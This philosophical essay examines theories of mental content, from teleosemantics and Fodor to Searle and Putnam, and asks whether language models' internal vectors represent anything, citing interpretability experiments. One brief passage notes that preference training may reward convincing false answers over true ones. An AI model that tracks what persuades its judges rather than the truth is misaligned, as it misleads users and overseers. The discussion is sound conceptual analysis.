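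Counting only causes that operate in normal conditions, such as good light and a reasonable distance, would not by itself settle what the state represents. Even in good light, a dog causes the state through an image on the retina, and we would still need a reason to say that the state represents the dog and not the image. We would also have to explain why a state that means *dog* in good light still means *dog* in the dark.

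### What the frog snaps at

A frog flicks its tongue at passing flies, but also at small dark pellets that an experimenter moves past it. Where frogs live, most small dark moving things are edible insects. There are therefore at least three ways to describe what the frog's visual state represents, and they differ on when the frog is wrong.

| If the state represents | Healthy fly | Edible beetle | Poisonous fly | Pellet |
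|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Food | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| A small dark moving thing | Right | Right | Right | Right |

The frog may snap in all four cases, so watching it snap doesn't tell us which description is correct.

Fred Dretske held in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) that a signal carries the information that something is F only if the signal makes it certain that the thing is F. Such a signal can't be mistaken, so he used learning to explain error. While a child learns to recognise dogs, her teacher corrects her until one of her internal states carries the information that a dog is present. The state keeps this content after the lessons end, and a fox can then set it off by mistake. Fodor objected that a fox would also have set it off during the lessons if one had turned up, so the state only ever carried the information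 *dog or fox*.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske relied more on functions. A state acquires the function of indicating F when learning gives it control over a movement because it indicates F. This allows for error, since a thing can fail to perform its function. But if F and G always occurred together during learning, we still can't say which one the state has the function of indicating. The account also explains little about the frog, which doesn't have to learn to snap.

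*Naturalizing Semantics* (1990) explains that Fodor's own answer relies on causal relations that hold at one time, whereas Dretske's relies on how a state acquired its role. According to Fodor, foxes cause the dog state only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing it, foxes would stop too, but dogs would go on causing it even if foxes didn't. He called this "asymmetric dependence" and took it to show that the state means *dog*.

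Fodor's theory favours *small dark moving thing* as the content of the frog's state, because flies and pellets both trigger the tongue by being small, dark and in motion. Fodor accepted this, so on his view the frog makes no mistake when it snaps at a pellet. The result depends on which of a fly's properties cause the frog's response, and *Fodor on causes of mentalese symbols* argues that his assumptions about such properties create a separate difficulty.

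We also need to know why foxes cause the state only because dogs do, and not the reverse. The obvious explanation, that the person uses the state to mean *dog* and sometimes misapplies it, assumes the meaning the theory was supposed to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same concern about circularity for every attempt so far to pick out the right causes. Like behaviour, asymmetric dependence also can't distinguish representing something as water from representing it as H₂O.

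### What the state is for

A heart too damaged to pump still has the function of pumping blood. On the most influential account, it has this function because earlier hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce by pumping blood. Teleosemantics applies this idea to inner states and treats misrepresentation as a failure to perform a function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* stresses that such norms are descriptive, so we can say that a heart is malfunctioning without implying that anyone ought to do anything.

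Ruth Millikan argues that a state's content depends on what the mechanism that *uses* the state needs. When a honeybee dances in the hive, other bees fly in the direction the dance indicates, and they find nectar only if the dance corresponds to where the nectar is. That correspondence gives the dance its content. The frog's tongue and stomach use its visual state, and the same mechanism fed the frog's ancestors only when the thing in front of them was food. Millikan concludes that the state represents food, so the frog is wrong about the pellet.

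Critics reply that users can need things the animal cannot recognise. In 1992, Paul Pietroski imagined animals called kimus, which climb a hill every dawn because they like the red glow of the sunrise. Predators called snorfs hunt in the valley at that hour, so the climb keeps the kimus alive. Millikan's theory seems to imply that the kimus represent the hilltop as free of snorfs, although they cannot recognise snorfs.

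Karen Neander looks at the mechanism that *produces* the state and asks what it has the function of responding to. Her main example is the toad, whose visual system responds to size, shape and movement, not to whether something is nutritious. On her view, a toad that snaps at a pellet has represented it correctly, even though it gets no food. This fits the way physiologists explain the toad's vision, and it still counts a state as mistaken if damaged cells produce it when nothing is there. But most people would think the toad mistakes the pellet for food, and Neander's view denies this. Egan points out in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science* that Neander limited her theory to low-level perception without concepts. It therefore doesn't tell us what makes a person judge a chair to be a step.

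PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* describes this indeterminacy as the main objection to teleosemantics. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) think the worry is misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. That may be right for a physiologist, who mainly needs to know what the toad's cells respond to, but anyone who asks what the toad takes the pellet *as* is asking about this difference. There may be no answer for a frog that would snap at pellets all day. If a frog spat them out and then avoided them, we would have more reason to say it had taken them as food.

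Even a theory that solved this problem might not settle finer aspects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, teleological theories generally explain what a state refers to, not its mode of presentation. They might establish that a state refers to Venus, but not whether it presents Venus as the evening star.

### Swampman

Donald Davidson imagined in 1987 that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by chance, turns it into an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. But it has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on Millikan's and Neander's theories its states have no functions and are not about anything. Many philosophers consider this absurd, since Swampman would climb on a chair to reach a book whenever Davidson would.

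Defenders of teleosemantics reply that they are describing the nature of thought, as chemists describe the nature of water, and that such a theory doesn't have to match our intuitions about every imaginary case. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the same result for a "Swamp LLM", an untrained language model whose random starting values happen to match those of a trained one. They argue that without a history of selection, nothing makes some of its outputs successes and others failures. Even brief further training could begin to change that. Ordinary copies of a trained model are different because the training explains their values.

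If, as this reply implies, Swampman does exactly what Davidson does but has no thoughts, it is hard to see how Davidson's thoughts explain his behavior. A defender can answer that the content of those thoughts explains how Davidson came to behave as he does, and that the state of his brain explains each particular movement.

### Errors that the system can detect

Mark Bickhard objects that, on these theories, only an observer can detect a system's errors. To know that the frog is wrong about a pellet, we have to know how frogs evolved or what would happen if flies stopped affecting them, and the frog knows neither. Bickhard argues that a system can't learn from errors it can't detect, so a theory of representation has to explain how a system could detect its own errors. The frog can't do this by comparing its state with the pellet, because it has access to the pellet only through its states.

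Bickhard's solution is to explain content in terms of anticipation. When the frog represents something as edible, its state indicates that snapping and swallowing will lead to certain further states. If those states don't follow, the indication was false, and the frog can register this without knowing anything about pellets. The idea resembles Husserl's account of disappointed expectations, but Bickhard doesn't start from a description of conscious experience.

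The household robot could meet this demand. Suppose it presses on the seat of a chair with half its own weight and predicts that the seat will sink by less than a centimetre, but the seat sinks by three. If the robot detects the mismatch, stops climbing and expects less of similar chairs in future, it has found and used an error in its own prediction. A thermostat, by contrast, never detects an error in its own temperature reading. When the room is colder than the setting, it changes the room, as Anscombe's shopper would change what is in his basket.

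An engineer may still have chosen what counts as a mismatch, and Bickhard traces the standard to what a system needs to keep itself going. Error also doesn't require detection, since Husserl's visitor might never have discovered that the woman was wax. A weaker and more plausible requirement is that a robot takes a chair as a step only if it *could* discover, in some circumstances, that the chair won't serve as one.

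### Wolves and snow

The frog's problem also arises in machine learning, where we can count the cases that matter. Suppose a classifier is trained on 1,000 photographs, half of wolves and half of dogs, and almost all the wolves are standing in snow. The classifier might learn to answer "wolf" when the animal is shaped like a wolf, or it might learn to answer "wolf" when there is snow.

| Photographs | Number | Wolf rule | Snow rule |
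|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | 490 | "Wolf", correct | "Wolf", correct |
| Wolf without snow | 10 | "Wolf", correct | "Dog", wrong |
| Dog in snow | 10 | "Dog", correct | "Wolf", wrong |
| Dog without snow | 490 | "Dog", correct | "Dog", correct |

Only 20 photographs separate the two rules, and the snow rule gets 98% of the answers right. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce its loss, a measure of error. For each photograph, the usual loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Suppose that each rule always gives a probability of 0.98 to the label it favours. The wolf rule then has an average loss of −ln 0.98, or about 0.020. The average loss for the snow rule is

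(980 × 0.0202 + 20 × 3.912) / 1,000 ≈ 0.098.

The 20 exceptions account for about four-fifths of that total, so training pushes the classifier away from the snow rule. If every wolf and no dog had been in snow, both rules would have had the same loss, and nothing in the labels would have pushed the classifier toward detecting wolves rather than snow.

But a loss of 0.020 doesn't show that the classifier learned the wolf rule. It could reach the same loss by following the snow rule and memorising the 20 exceptions. The engineer can find out by testing it on 200 new photographs, 100 of wolves on grass and 100 of dogs in snow. If it follows the wolf rule, it should get nearly all of them right, and if it follows the snow rule, nearly all of them wrong, whether or not it memorised the old exceptions. She could also edit the snow out of a photograph and see whether the answer changes.

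Suppose the tests show that the classifier responds to snow. When it answers "wolf" to a dog in snow, we could call it a poor wolf detector that has mistaken the dog for a wolf, or a good snow detector with a misleading label. More photographs can't settle which description is right, because both predict the same answers. Neander's and Fodor's theories favour the second description. On Millikan's theory, the verdict depends on what uses the answer, so if the answer sets off an alarm that protects sheep, her theory favours the first.

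Training kept the classifier's response to snow because it usually led to the label a person had given the photograph. If someone had labelled five huskies as wolves, training would have rewarded the classifier for repeating the mistake. So even a classifier that recognised every wolf might have the function of matching people's labels rather than detecting wolves.

### The vector grounding problem

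In 1990, Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which each word is defined only by other words. Coelho Mollo and Millière see the same difficulty in the vectors that language models compute with. The vector grounding problem is the question of how these vectors could refer to anything in the world without people to interpret them. Linking a word to a picture doesn't solve the problem, because it only links one representation to another.

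Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for solving the problem. First, a state must carry information about a thing through some causal connection, and the system must use the state because it carries that information. Second, a history of selection or learning must have given the state the function of carrying that information, since otherwise the state couldn't misrepresent anything. They think language models have the causal connection through the people who wrote their training text. Most of us know about enriched uranium only from other people, which is a similarly indirect connection, yet we can still think about it.

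The history is harder to supply, because a model first learns to predict text whether or not the text is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on later training, in which people compare pairs of answers and an algorithm makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. If they prefer accurate answers, training selects internal states that help the model get the facts right. Those states can have the function of helping it do so even if the model still makes things up.

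More tentatively, they argue that predicting text is sometimes enough. Researchers trained a network, Othello-GPT, only to predict moves in records of the board game Othello, and it developed internal states that corresponded to the pieces on the board. When the researchers changed a state so that a piece counted as "mine" instead of "yours", the network predicted moves that suited the altered board.

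The argument from human preferences runs into the problem of the labels, because judges choose the answer that *seems* accurate to them. When a false answer is more convincing than a true one, training rewards the false one. Whether a state has the function of tracking the truth or of convincing the judges depends on how often the true answer and the convincing answer differed in training, and which one the judges then rewarded. Judges who check the facts can reward the true answer even when a false one is more convincing, so they serve the same purpose as training images of wolves on grass.

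Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. If engineers attach a language model to a robot but don't train the model on the results of the robot's actions, the body doesn't help determine what the model's states refer to. But a model that learns from whether the robot succeeds may gain new functions.

### Grindrod on words and their histories

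Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that language models have mental states with content. A model could learn to predict an invented language whose words referred to nothing, so learning to predict text doesn't by itself give a model functions that involve the world. Grindrod also finds it odd that a minor final stage of training should determine whether a model has intentionality. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how impressive a system is has nothing to do with whether its states represent anything, since quite simple organisms have states that do. That seems right. The invented language also shows only that prediction *can* succeed without tracking anything in the world. It doesn't show how a model succeeds in predicting records of a real game.

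Grindrod starts from the meaning of words instead. For Millikan, words have lineages, much as hearts do. People keep reproducing a word because its effects are useful to both speakers and hearers, and each use inherits its meaning from this history, whatever the speaker has in mind. An ant that happens to trace "Nero" in the sand is not continuing the word's history. Grindrod argues that a language model does continue it, because the model learned from a vast record of people using words and became sensitive to why they use them. He contrasts this with a "bigram" model, which chooses each word based only on the previous one. But this looks like a difference of degree, since people's reasons for using words also help to explain the word pairs that a bigram model learns.

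Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, object that a language model could exploit a mapping between words and the world without doing so intentionally, and conclude that Millikan's theory can't justify attributing mental properties to models. If "intentionally" means "on purpose", the objection doesn't count against Grindrod, who sets mental states aside. Bees presumably don't match their dances to the nectar on purpose either. But it does limit what follows about taking-as. A model's sentence "this chair will serve as a step" may present the chair as a step because of the history of English, even if nothing in the model takes the chair as anything.

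Freire and colleagues also warn that a network may not use information that researchers can decode from it. This concern mostly doesn't apply to the Othello experiment, because changing the network's internal state changed the moves it predicted.

### Whether training gives a system functions of its own

If a function depends on a designer's intentions, it can't be the source of original intentionality, because those intentions are already about something. Engineers choose a network's task, training data and loss, so a trained network can seem to have only its makers' purposes.

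But engineers don't usually choose a network's internal states. The training algorithm keeps whatever reduces the loss. The engineer with the photographs wanted a wolf detector, but training produced a response to snow because snow led to the right label 980 times out of 1,000. If that response has a function, she didn't intend it. Similarly, shepherds bred dogs to herd sheep, but we wouldn't say that a sheepdog's perception of a sheep is about the sheep only because of what the shepherds intended.

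If a ski resort buys the classifier and renames its "wolf" output "snow", the output's meaning changes at once, because that meaning always derived from what the owners intended. Daniel Dennett's vending machine similarly gets a new function when its owner moves it to a country with different coins. But renaming the output doesn't change why training kept the classifier's internal states, so the functions those states got from training don't depend on what the owners now intend.

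A sheepdog can also go hungry or get hurt, whereas a wrong answer does no harm to the classifier. Philosophers who trace all norms to staying alive will therefore deny that the classifier has any functions of its own. Those who accept that selection by training can give it functions still have to ask how specific those functions are. Training can favour one aspect over another only through cases where one is present without the other. If every wolf in the photographs had stood in snow and every dog on grass, there might be no fact about whether the classifier's state had the function of indicating wolves or snow.

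## How a language model represents a word in one sense rather than another

The engineer with the wolf photographs changed the pictures and so found out what her classifier responded to. Researchers can also examine the numbers a network computes on the way to an answer. In a language model, the numbers that represent a word depend on the words before it. If a model does anything like taking a word in one sense rather than another, we should expect to find it in these numbers.

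### From text to vectors

A program first cuts the text into tokens. A common word is usually a single token, and a rare one may be several. Every token in the model's vocabulary has a stored vector, typically thousands of numbers learned in training. At this stage, "bank" has the same vector in "river bank" as in "savings bank".

The model then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the vector at every position in the text. A layer's two main parts are attention, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each position separately. The model uses the last layer's vector to calculate how likely each token is to come next.

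For attention, the model uses parameters learned in training to compute three vectors from the vector at each position. The "query" represents the kind of information relevant to that position, the "key" represents the kind of information available there, and the "value" represents the information the position passes on. To update "bank", the model compares its query with the keys of "bank" itself and of every earlier token. For each comparison, it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results to get a score. The model turns the scores into weights and adds the weighted average of the values to the vector for "bank".

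### "Bank" in two numbers

Suppose vectors had only two numbers, the first for money and the second for rivers. "Bank" starts at (1, 1), halfway between the two. The text is "the river bank", and for simplicity, each token's query, key and value all equal its vector. To get the weights, we raise *e* to the power of each score and divide each result by their sum, 28.47.

| Token | Vector (money, river) | Score with "bank" | *e* to that power | Attention weight |
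|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.035 |
| river | (0, 3) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.705 |
| bank | (1, 1) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.259 |

The weighted average of the three vectors is about (0.26, 2.38). Adding it to the original (1, 1) moves "bank" to (1.26, 3.38).

We can measure how far this changes the direction of the vector for "bank" with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Before attention, "bank" has a similarity of 0.71 to both the money direction and the river direction. Afterwards, its similarity is 0.94 to the river direction and 0.35 to the money direction. If we replace "river" with "savings", whose vector is (3, 0), the similarity is 0.94 to the money direction and 0.35 to the river direction.

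In a real model, the numbers in a vector do not have labels such as "river". Word order also matters, because attention in the usual kind of language model cannot use later words. In "the bank of the river", "river" comes after "bank", so the vector at "bank" leaves the sense ambiguous, and the model has to determine it at later positions.

### Three grades of evidence

Researchers who claim that a model represents something as F may have found any of three things.

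| Finding | How to test it | What it would look like for "bank" |
|---|---|---|
| F can be read out | Try to recover F from the model's vectors | The vectors alone are enough to tell river banks from savings banks |
| The model uses F | Remove F and see whether the model does worse | The model no longer continues the text with boats and water |
| Changing F has the expected effect | Replace F with something else | After reading "river bank", the model writes about loans |

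Reading information out of a model is the weakest evidence that the model uses it, because the information may be present without affecting the response. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call a representation "inert" in a given context if it plays no causal role in the model's response. Removing a feature tests for a causal role, but it may also do general damage, so researchers need to compare it with removing something random of the same size. Replacing the feature with another gives the evidence that is hardest to explain away, because random damage would seldom produce the specific wrong answer expected from the replacement.

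### Familiar words in new roles

A prompt can give a word a role it never had in training. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They moved at random from each word to one of its neighbours, listed the words they passed, and gave the list to the open model Llama-3.1-8B. To continue the list correctly, the model had to name a neighbour of the last word, but the prompt did not describe the grid.

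As the list got longer, the model's vectors for the words arranged themselves in a grid as well. When Park and colleagues used a ring instead, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, as we might expect of two fruits. By layer 26 they were at opposite ends, where the ring had put them. To measure the change, the researchers added up the squared distances between the vectors of neighbouring words:

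E = Σ A*ᵢⱼ* ‖h*ᵢ* − h*ⱼ*‖²

Here h*ᵢ* is the average vector for word *i*, and A*ᵢⱼ* is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The total fell as the list grew, and it reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly. A model that only copied pairs it had already seen would have improved along a different curve.

Park and colleagues put the seven days of the week on a ring in a shuffled order. The two directions in which the model's vectors for the days varied most still showed the usual order, and the next two showed the shuffled one. With a long enough list, the model's predictions followed the shuffled order. The vector for "Monday" therefore contained its place in both orders, and the context determined which one guided the answer.

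The researchers also shifted the vector of the last word in the list to where another word's vector lay, and checked whether the model now named a neighbour of that other word. On the ring, it did so 61% of the time when they adjusted two directions and 77% when they adjusted three, compared with 20% when they changed nothing. They call this analysis preliminary and think these directions explain only part of the model's predictions.

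The two-number example suggests a modest explanation for some of this. Attention mixes earlier words into later ones, so words that often appear next to each other may end up with similar vectors, just as "bank" moved towards "river". A model could therefore form a grid in its vectors without being able to use it for anything else.

That is roughly what Lepori and colleagues found. Four open models reorganised their vectors in the same way. The researchers then showed the models pairs of words that followed a rule, such as matching each word with the one two steps below it on the grid, and asked them to complete a new pair. On the four-by-four grid, the models got about 40% right. Some scored above 75% when the prompt stated where each word was, so the rule was not the main difficulty. The words' vectors also reflected the grid less well in the example pairs than they had in the list. Four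 leading 2025 models that reason in writing before answering did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

For the open models, "apple" had a new role while they continued the list, but largely lost it when the task changed. A person who takes a chair as a step can act on this in many more ways, such as climbing on the chair, warning a child not to climb on it, or looking for a taller one.

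### Exchanging one concept for another

The most detailed evidence comes from a paper that Anthropic published in July 2026. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They calculated how a small change to the vector at one position affects the final vectors there and at later positions, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

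J*ₗ* = average of ∂h(final, *t*′) / ∂h(*l*, *t*)

In this formula, h(*l*, *t*) is the vector in layer *l* at position *t*, and *t*′ is the same position or a later one. J*ₗ* let the researchers assign each token in the vocabulary a direction that generally makes the model more likely to produce that token at some point. Their method, which they call the Jacobian lens, turns any vector inside the model into a ranked list of words.

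When the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet answers 8. The word "spider" isn't in the prompt or the answer, but the lens detects it in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the vector's "spider" and "ant" components and left the rest unchanged, the model answered 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, such swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the model identified the animal first and then used it to find the answer, and that the "spider" direction doesn't simply contain some of the answer "8".

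A stronger test is whether several consequences change together. Anyone who took France for China would be wrong about its capital, language and continent. The researchers made the same exchange in prompts about each of these, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. They then tried 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The exchange produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words, and most failures occurred where the lens had detected little of the original concept. The successes should interest an inferentialist because replacing one concept changed several of the things that follow from it.

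The same paper gives a clear example of a concept that researchers can read out but that the model uses only for some tasks. When Sonnet read a passage in Spanish, the lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in every task. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model said that the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it still noticed when a French sentence had been inserted. Some other representation of the language must have guided these responses, so we can't simply say that the model now took the passage as French.

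Gurnee and colleagues also made the input itself ambiguous by filling the gap in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a blend of the vectors for two countries. In the early layers, the model's vector reflected the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it lay close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them at a certain proportion. As with the duck-rabbit, the result was one reading rather than a mixture. But a blend of two countries is not a word with two senses, and nothing in the experiment made the model alternate between readings of the same input.

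The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it may list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related. Taking something *as* something links an aspect to an object, so a list of aspects is not enough to show it. In one experiment, the researchers told Sonnet to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied out a sentence about an old painting that hung crookedly on the wall. Midway through "crookedly", the lens's top word was "orange", but nobody would conclude that the model took the painting, or the word, as an orange. Finding a concept at a word's position therefore doesn't show that the model takes the word in that way. The exchanges are better evidence, because they show what the model goes on to say about *France*.

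Outside checks are valuable because Anthropic was studying its own models. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on the paper in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, which followed several rounds of exchanges with one of its authors. They say that the paper changed partly in response to their questions. *J-Space*, a post on Hugging Face, describes an attempt to reproduce a small example on an open model. Neither is an independent replication of the main experiments.

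### Attention as metaphor

Marc Heimann and Anne-Friederike Hübener have compared language models with theories of language from Heidegger and the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan. In *Violent Hermeneutics* (2026), Heimann argues that the associations among a model's vectors approximate Heidegger's "as"-relation. As he reads Heidegger, a word gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other words, such as the relation between "grass" and "green", and statements rest on these relations. Heimann sees a strong parallel in language models, which rely on the relative positions of vectors rather than formal rules.

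With association alone, a model could only repeat links that already exist. Heimann therefore borrows Lacan's distinction between metonymy, which uses an established link (as when "sail" stands for a ship), and metaphor, which can create a new one. He thinks attention functions as metaphor. When "lawyer" attends to "shark", the model mixes information from "shark" into the vector for "lawyer", and the feed-forward network then consolidates the result.

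To demonstrate this, he gave Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with about a billion parameters, two paragraphs in the style of a detective story in which the phrase "neon loneliness" occurs twice. He reports that "neon" becomes more similar to "loneliness", though only "in a very broad sense".

Repeating Heimann's test with the same text and model will give the same result, as he points out, but it won't show how general that result is. This case also has simpler explanations. The model processes the first "neon" before it reaches "loneliness", but by the second it has processed the whole phrase and may just be predicting "loneliness" again, since the vector at each position also serves to predict the next token. The vectors for the words of a passage might also become more alike whatever the words mean. To rule out these explanations, he would need to compare many texts with versions that repeat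 a literal phrase such as "neon tube" in the same places. Even then, he would have shown only that the similarity can be read out, not that the model uses it.

Attention mixes the features of words in literal and figurative phrases alike, so this mixing can't be what makes a phrase a metaphor, and more texts would not change that. In the two-number example, "bank" took on features of "river", though "river bank" is a literal phrase. Heimann says that to disprove his comparison, someone would have to show that these models work neither by association nor by substitution. By that standard, the comparison would hold for almost any system that combines vectors.

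A more basic objection to the comparison with Heidegger is that the "as" in *Being and Time* belongs first of all to dealing with things, as when a carpenter silently puts aside a hammer that is too heavy. A hammer's relation to nails is not a relation between the words "hammer" and "nail". Heimann quotes Heidegger's remark that the "as" comes before any explicit statement, but that does not make it a relation between words. In section 34, Heidegger even says that words grow out of meanings that are already there.

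Heimann has more support in Heidegger's later work, where single words such as the Greek *physis* are central to how a whole age understands being. But that theory differs from Heidegger's account of the workshop. If language models resemble the later theory, that is little evidence about whether they can take a hammer as too heavy.

Heimann argues that the model has no inner world. In his view, it only "performs" a world when someone gives it a text, and it has no attitude towards the possibilities that its calculations open up. He thinks a new metaphor has to come from the person who writes the prompt. Yet he also writes that a model discloses a world in Heidegger's sense, though a different kind from ours. The two claims are hard to reconcile, unless the model discloses this world to the people who read its output.

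### What the aspects are aspects of

The swaps of spider for ant and France for China are good evidence that a model's internal states can present something in one way rather than another, and that this guides what the model writes. It is harder to say what those states present, because when "bank" moves towards the river direction, the thing presented could be the word or the riverside.

If the object is the word, the model takes a string of letters as a word with a certain sense. That would be a real but modest kind of taking, somewhat like realising that a pattern of arabesques is writing, and it would not involve taking a strip of grass as a place to sit. If the object is the riverside, the model's states have to be about riversides. Experiments of this kind can't establish that, because they relate the network's internal states only to its output text. Whether those states are about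 things in the world depends on what training selected them for.

Searle required that an aspect matter to the agent, so these may still not be aspects *for* the model. Whether "spider" or "ant" is active affects the model's next words, and someone who thinks that taking-as consists in such differences will accept this as enough. Searle would not, since what a pocket calculator displays also depends on its internal states. A more accurate lens wouldn't settle this disagreement, because both sides could accept everything it showed.

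The names of the aspects are also open to doubt. In the two-number example, we stipulated that one number stood for money and the other for rivers. The Jacobian lens's labels are less arbitrary because they come from tokens the model tends to produce, but only someone who understands English can read "spider" as the name of an animal.

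## Whether a machine's symbols exist only for those who read them

People also supply the labels for a computer's circuits. Consider a circuit with two input wires and one output wire, each at either 0 or 5 volts. The output is at 5 volts only when both inputs are. An engineer who counts 5 volts as 1 will say the circuit computes AND, since it gives 1 only for two 1s. Another engineer, who counts 0 volts as 1, will say it computes OR, since it gives 1 whenever at least one input is 1.

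| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high counts as 1 | If low counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| 0, 5 | 0 | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 5, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| 5, 5 | 5 | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, use the example of a circuit to argue that what a machine computes always depends partly on an observer. An engineer who reads 5 volts in the circuit as 1 is taking something as something. If all of a machine's symbols depend on such readings, the machine may have no symbols of its own.

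The circuit's use does not settle whether it computes AND or OR. Suppose it is part of a burglar alarm with two windows. Each input is high while its window is shut, and a bell rings when the output goes low. We can say that the bell rings if one window *or* the other is open. We can also say that it stays silent if one window *and* the other are shut. Both sentences describe the same alarm, so nothing about how it works could make one true and the other false. There may be no fact about whether the circuit is really an AND or an OR, and the alarm does not depend on there being one.

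### Searle's two arguments

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined himself shut in a room with sheets of Chinese characters, which he can't read. When characters are passed in, he uses a rulebook in English to choose which ones to pass out, identifying them only by their shapes. The rules are so good that people outside think they are corresponding with someone fluent, but Searle understands none of it. He argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

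Many critics reply that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. The critics can insist that he would then be carrying out a process that understands Chinese, even though he doesn't. This sounds strange, but the fact that Searle doesn't understand Chinese doesn't refute it.

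Others suggest putting the program in a robot with a camera and motors. Searle replies that the camera would only send him more symbols he can't read, and that anyone who asks for one has already conceded that understanding takes more than a program. He is right about the concession, but it only counts against the view that a program is enough. Searle himself held that only a machine could think, and that it had to be a brain or something with the same causal powers, so his argument doesn't rule out thinking machines.

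In the Chinese room argument, Searle assumed that computers manipulate symbols. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he denied even this. He argued that being a symbol is not a physical property, as mass and charge are, so a voltage is a "1" only for someone who uses it as one. He claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a 1980s word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matched the program's structure. He allowed that a stricter definition of computation might exclude the wall, but thought a real computer's states would still be symbols only relative to an observer.

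### Putnam's stone and Chalmers's reply

Hilary Putnam had done much to popularise functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its role in a system and not by what the system is made of. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he turned against it, arguing that almost any object implements any finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them.

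Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B every minute. A stone is warming in the sun, and at four successive minutes its temperature is 20.0, 20.1, 20.2 and 20.3 degrees. We can define A as "20.0 or 20.2 degrees" and B as "20.1 or 20.3 degrees". The stone then goes through A, B, A and B, as the automaton requires. We can match a longer program by listing more of the stone's physical states, provided the stone never repeats one exactly.

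If the automaton has inputs and outputs, the object must have them too, but this method sets no further condition on the object's inner states. Putnam concluded that functionalism would collapse into behaviourism, because having a certain organisation would amount to behaving as if one had it. Bishop and Nasuto add that if the right computation were enough for consciousness, stones would be conscious.

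David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that an object must do more than match a single run, because an automaton's rules also cover what would have happened under other conditions. If a cloud had passed over, the stone might have cooled to 19.8 degrees, which is on neither list, whereas the automaton would still have moved from A to B. Chalmers noticed that even this requirement is too weak for automata without inputs, because an object containing something like a clock and a dial could meet it. He therefore required the automaton's states to have several parts, each corresponding to a separate part of the object, and required the object's parts to affect one another as the program specifies. A computer's memory cells meet this requirement, but the parts of a stone almost certainly don't.

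*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) illustrates how two systems with the same outputs can respond differently to interference. It compares a small network that settles into stored patterns with a lookup table that gives the same outputs. If we change one unit of the network, the network either corrects the change or settles into a different pattern. Changing an intermediate state of the lookup table has no comparable effect.

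Chalmers's conditions rule out the stone and probably the wall. They don't determine whether the circuit computes AND or OR, because both readings correctly describe its output for all four combinations of inputs, including those that never occur. Bishop and Nasuto accept that fewer readings fit a system as it becomes more complex, but insist that some choice about what counts as high always remains.

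### Which voltages belong together

Exchanging 0 and 1 leaves the same voltages grouped together. Oron Shagrir raised a harder case in *Content, Computation and Externalism* (2001), using a device whose voltages we can group in more than one way. Suppose our circuit also has a middle level. Its output is high when both inputs are high, low when both are low, and in the middle otherwise. The circuit computes AND if we count only high as 1, and OR if we count both high and middle as 1. These descriptions pick out different patterns, since the first groups the middle level with low and the second groups it with high.

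Shagrir holds that such a device has both structures at once, and that what its states represent determines which structure is relevant to its computation. If only people could give the states their content, the relevant structure would still depend on an observer. But if evolution or training can give a state the function of indicating something, that function could favour one grouping without anyone reading the device. Bishop and Nasuto object that natural selection favours mechanisms for what they do and leaves open which computational description fits them. That is true of AND and OR in the two-level circuit, but an animal with a three-level circuit inside it might survive only if the middle level is treated as high.

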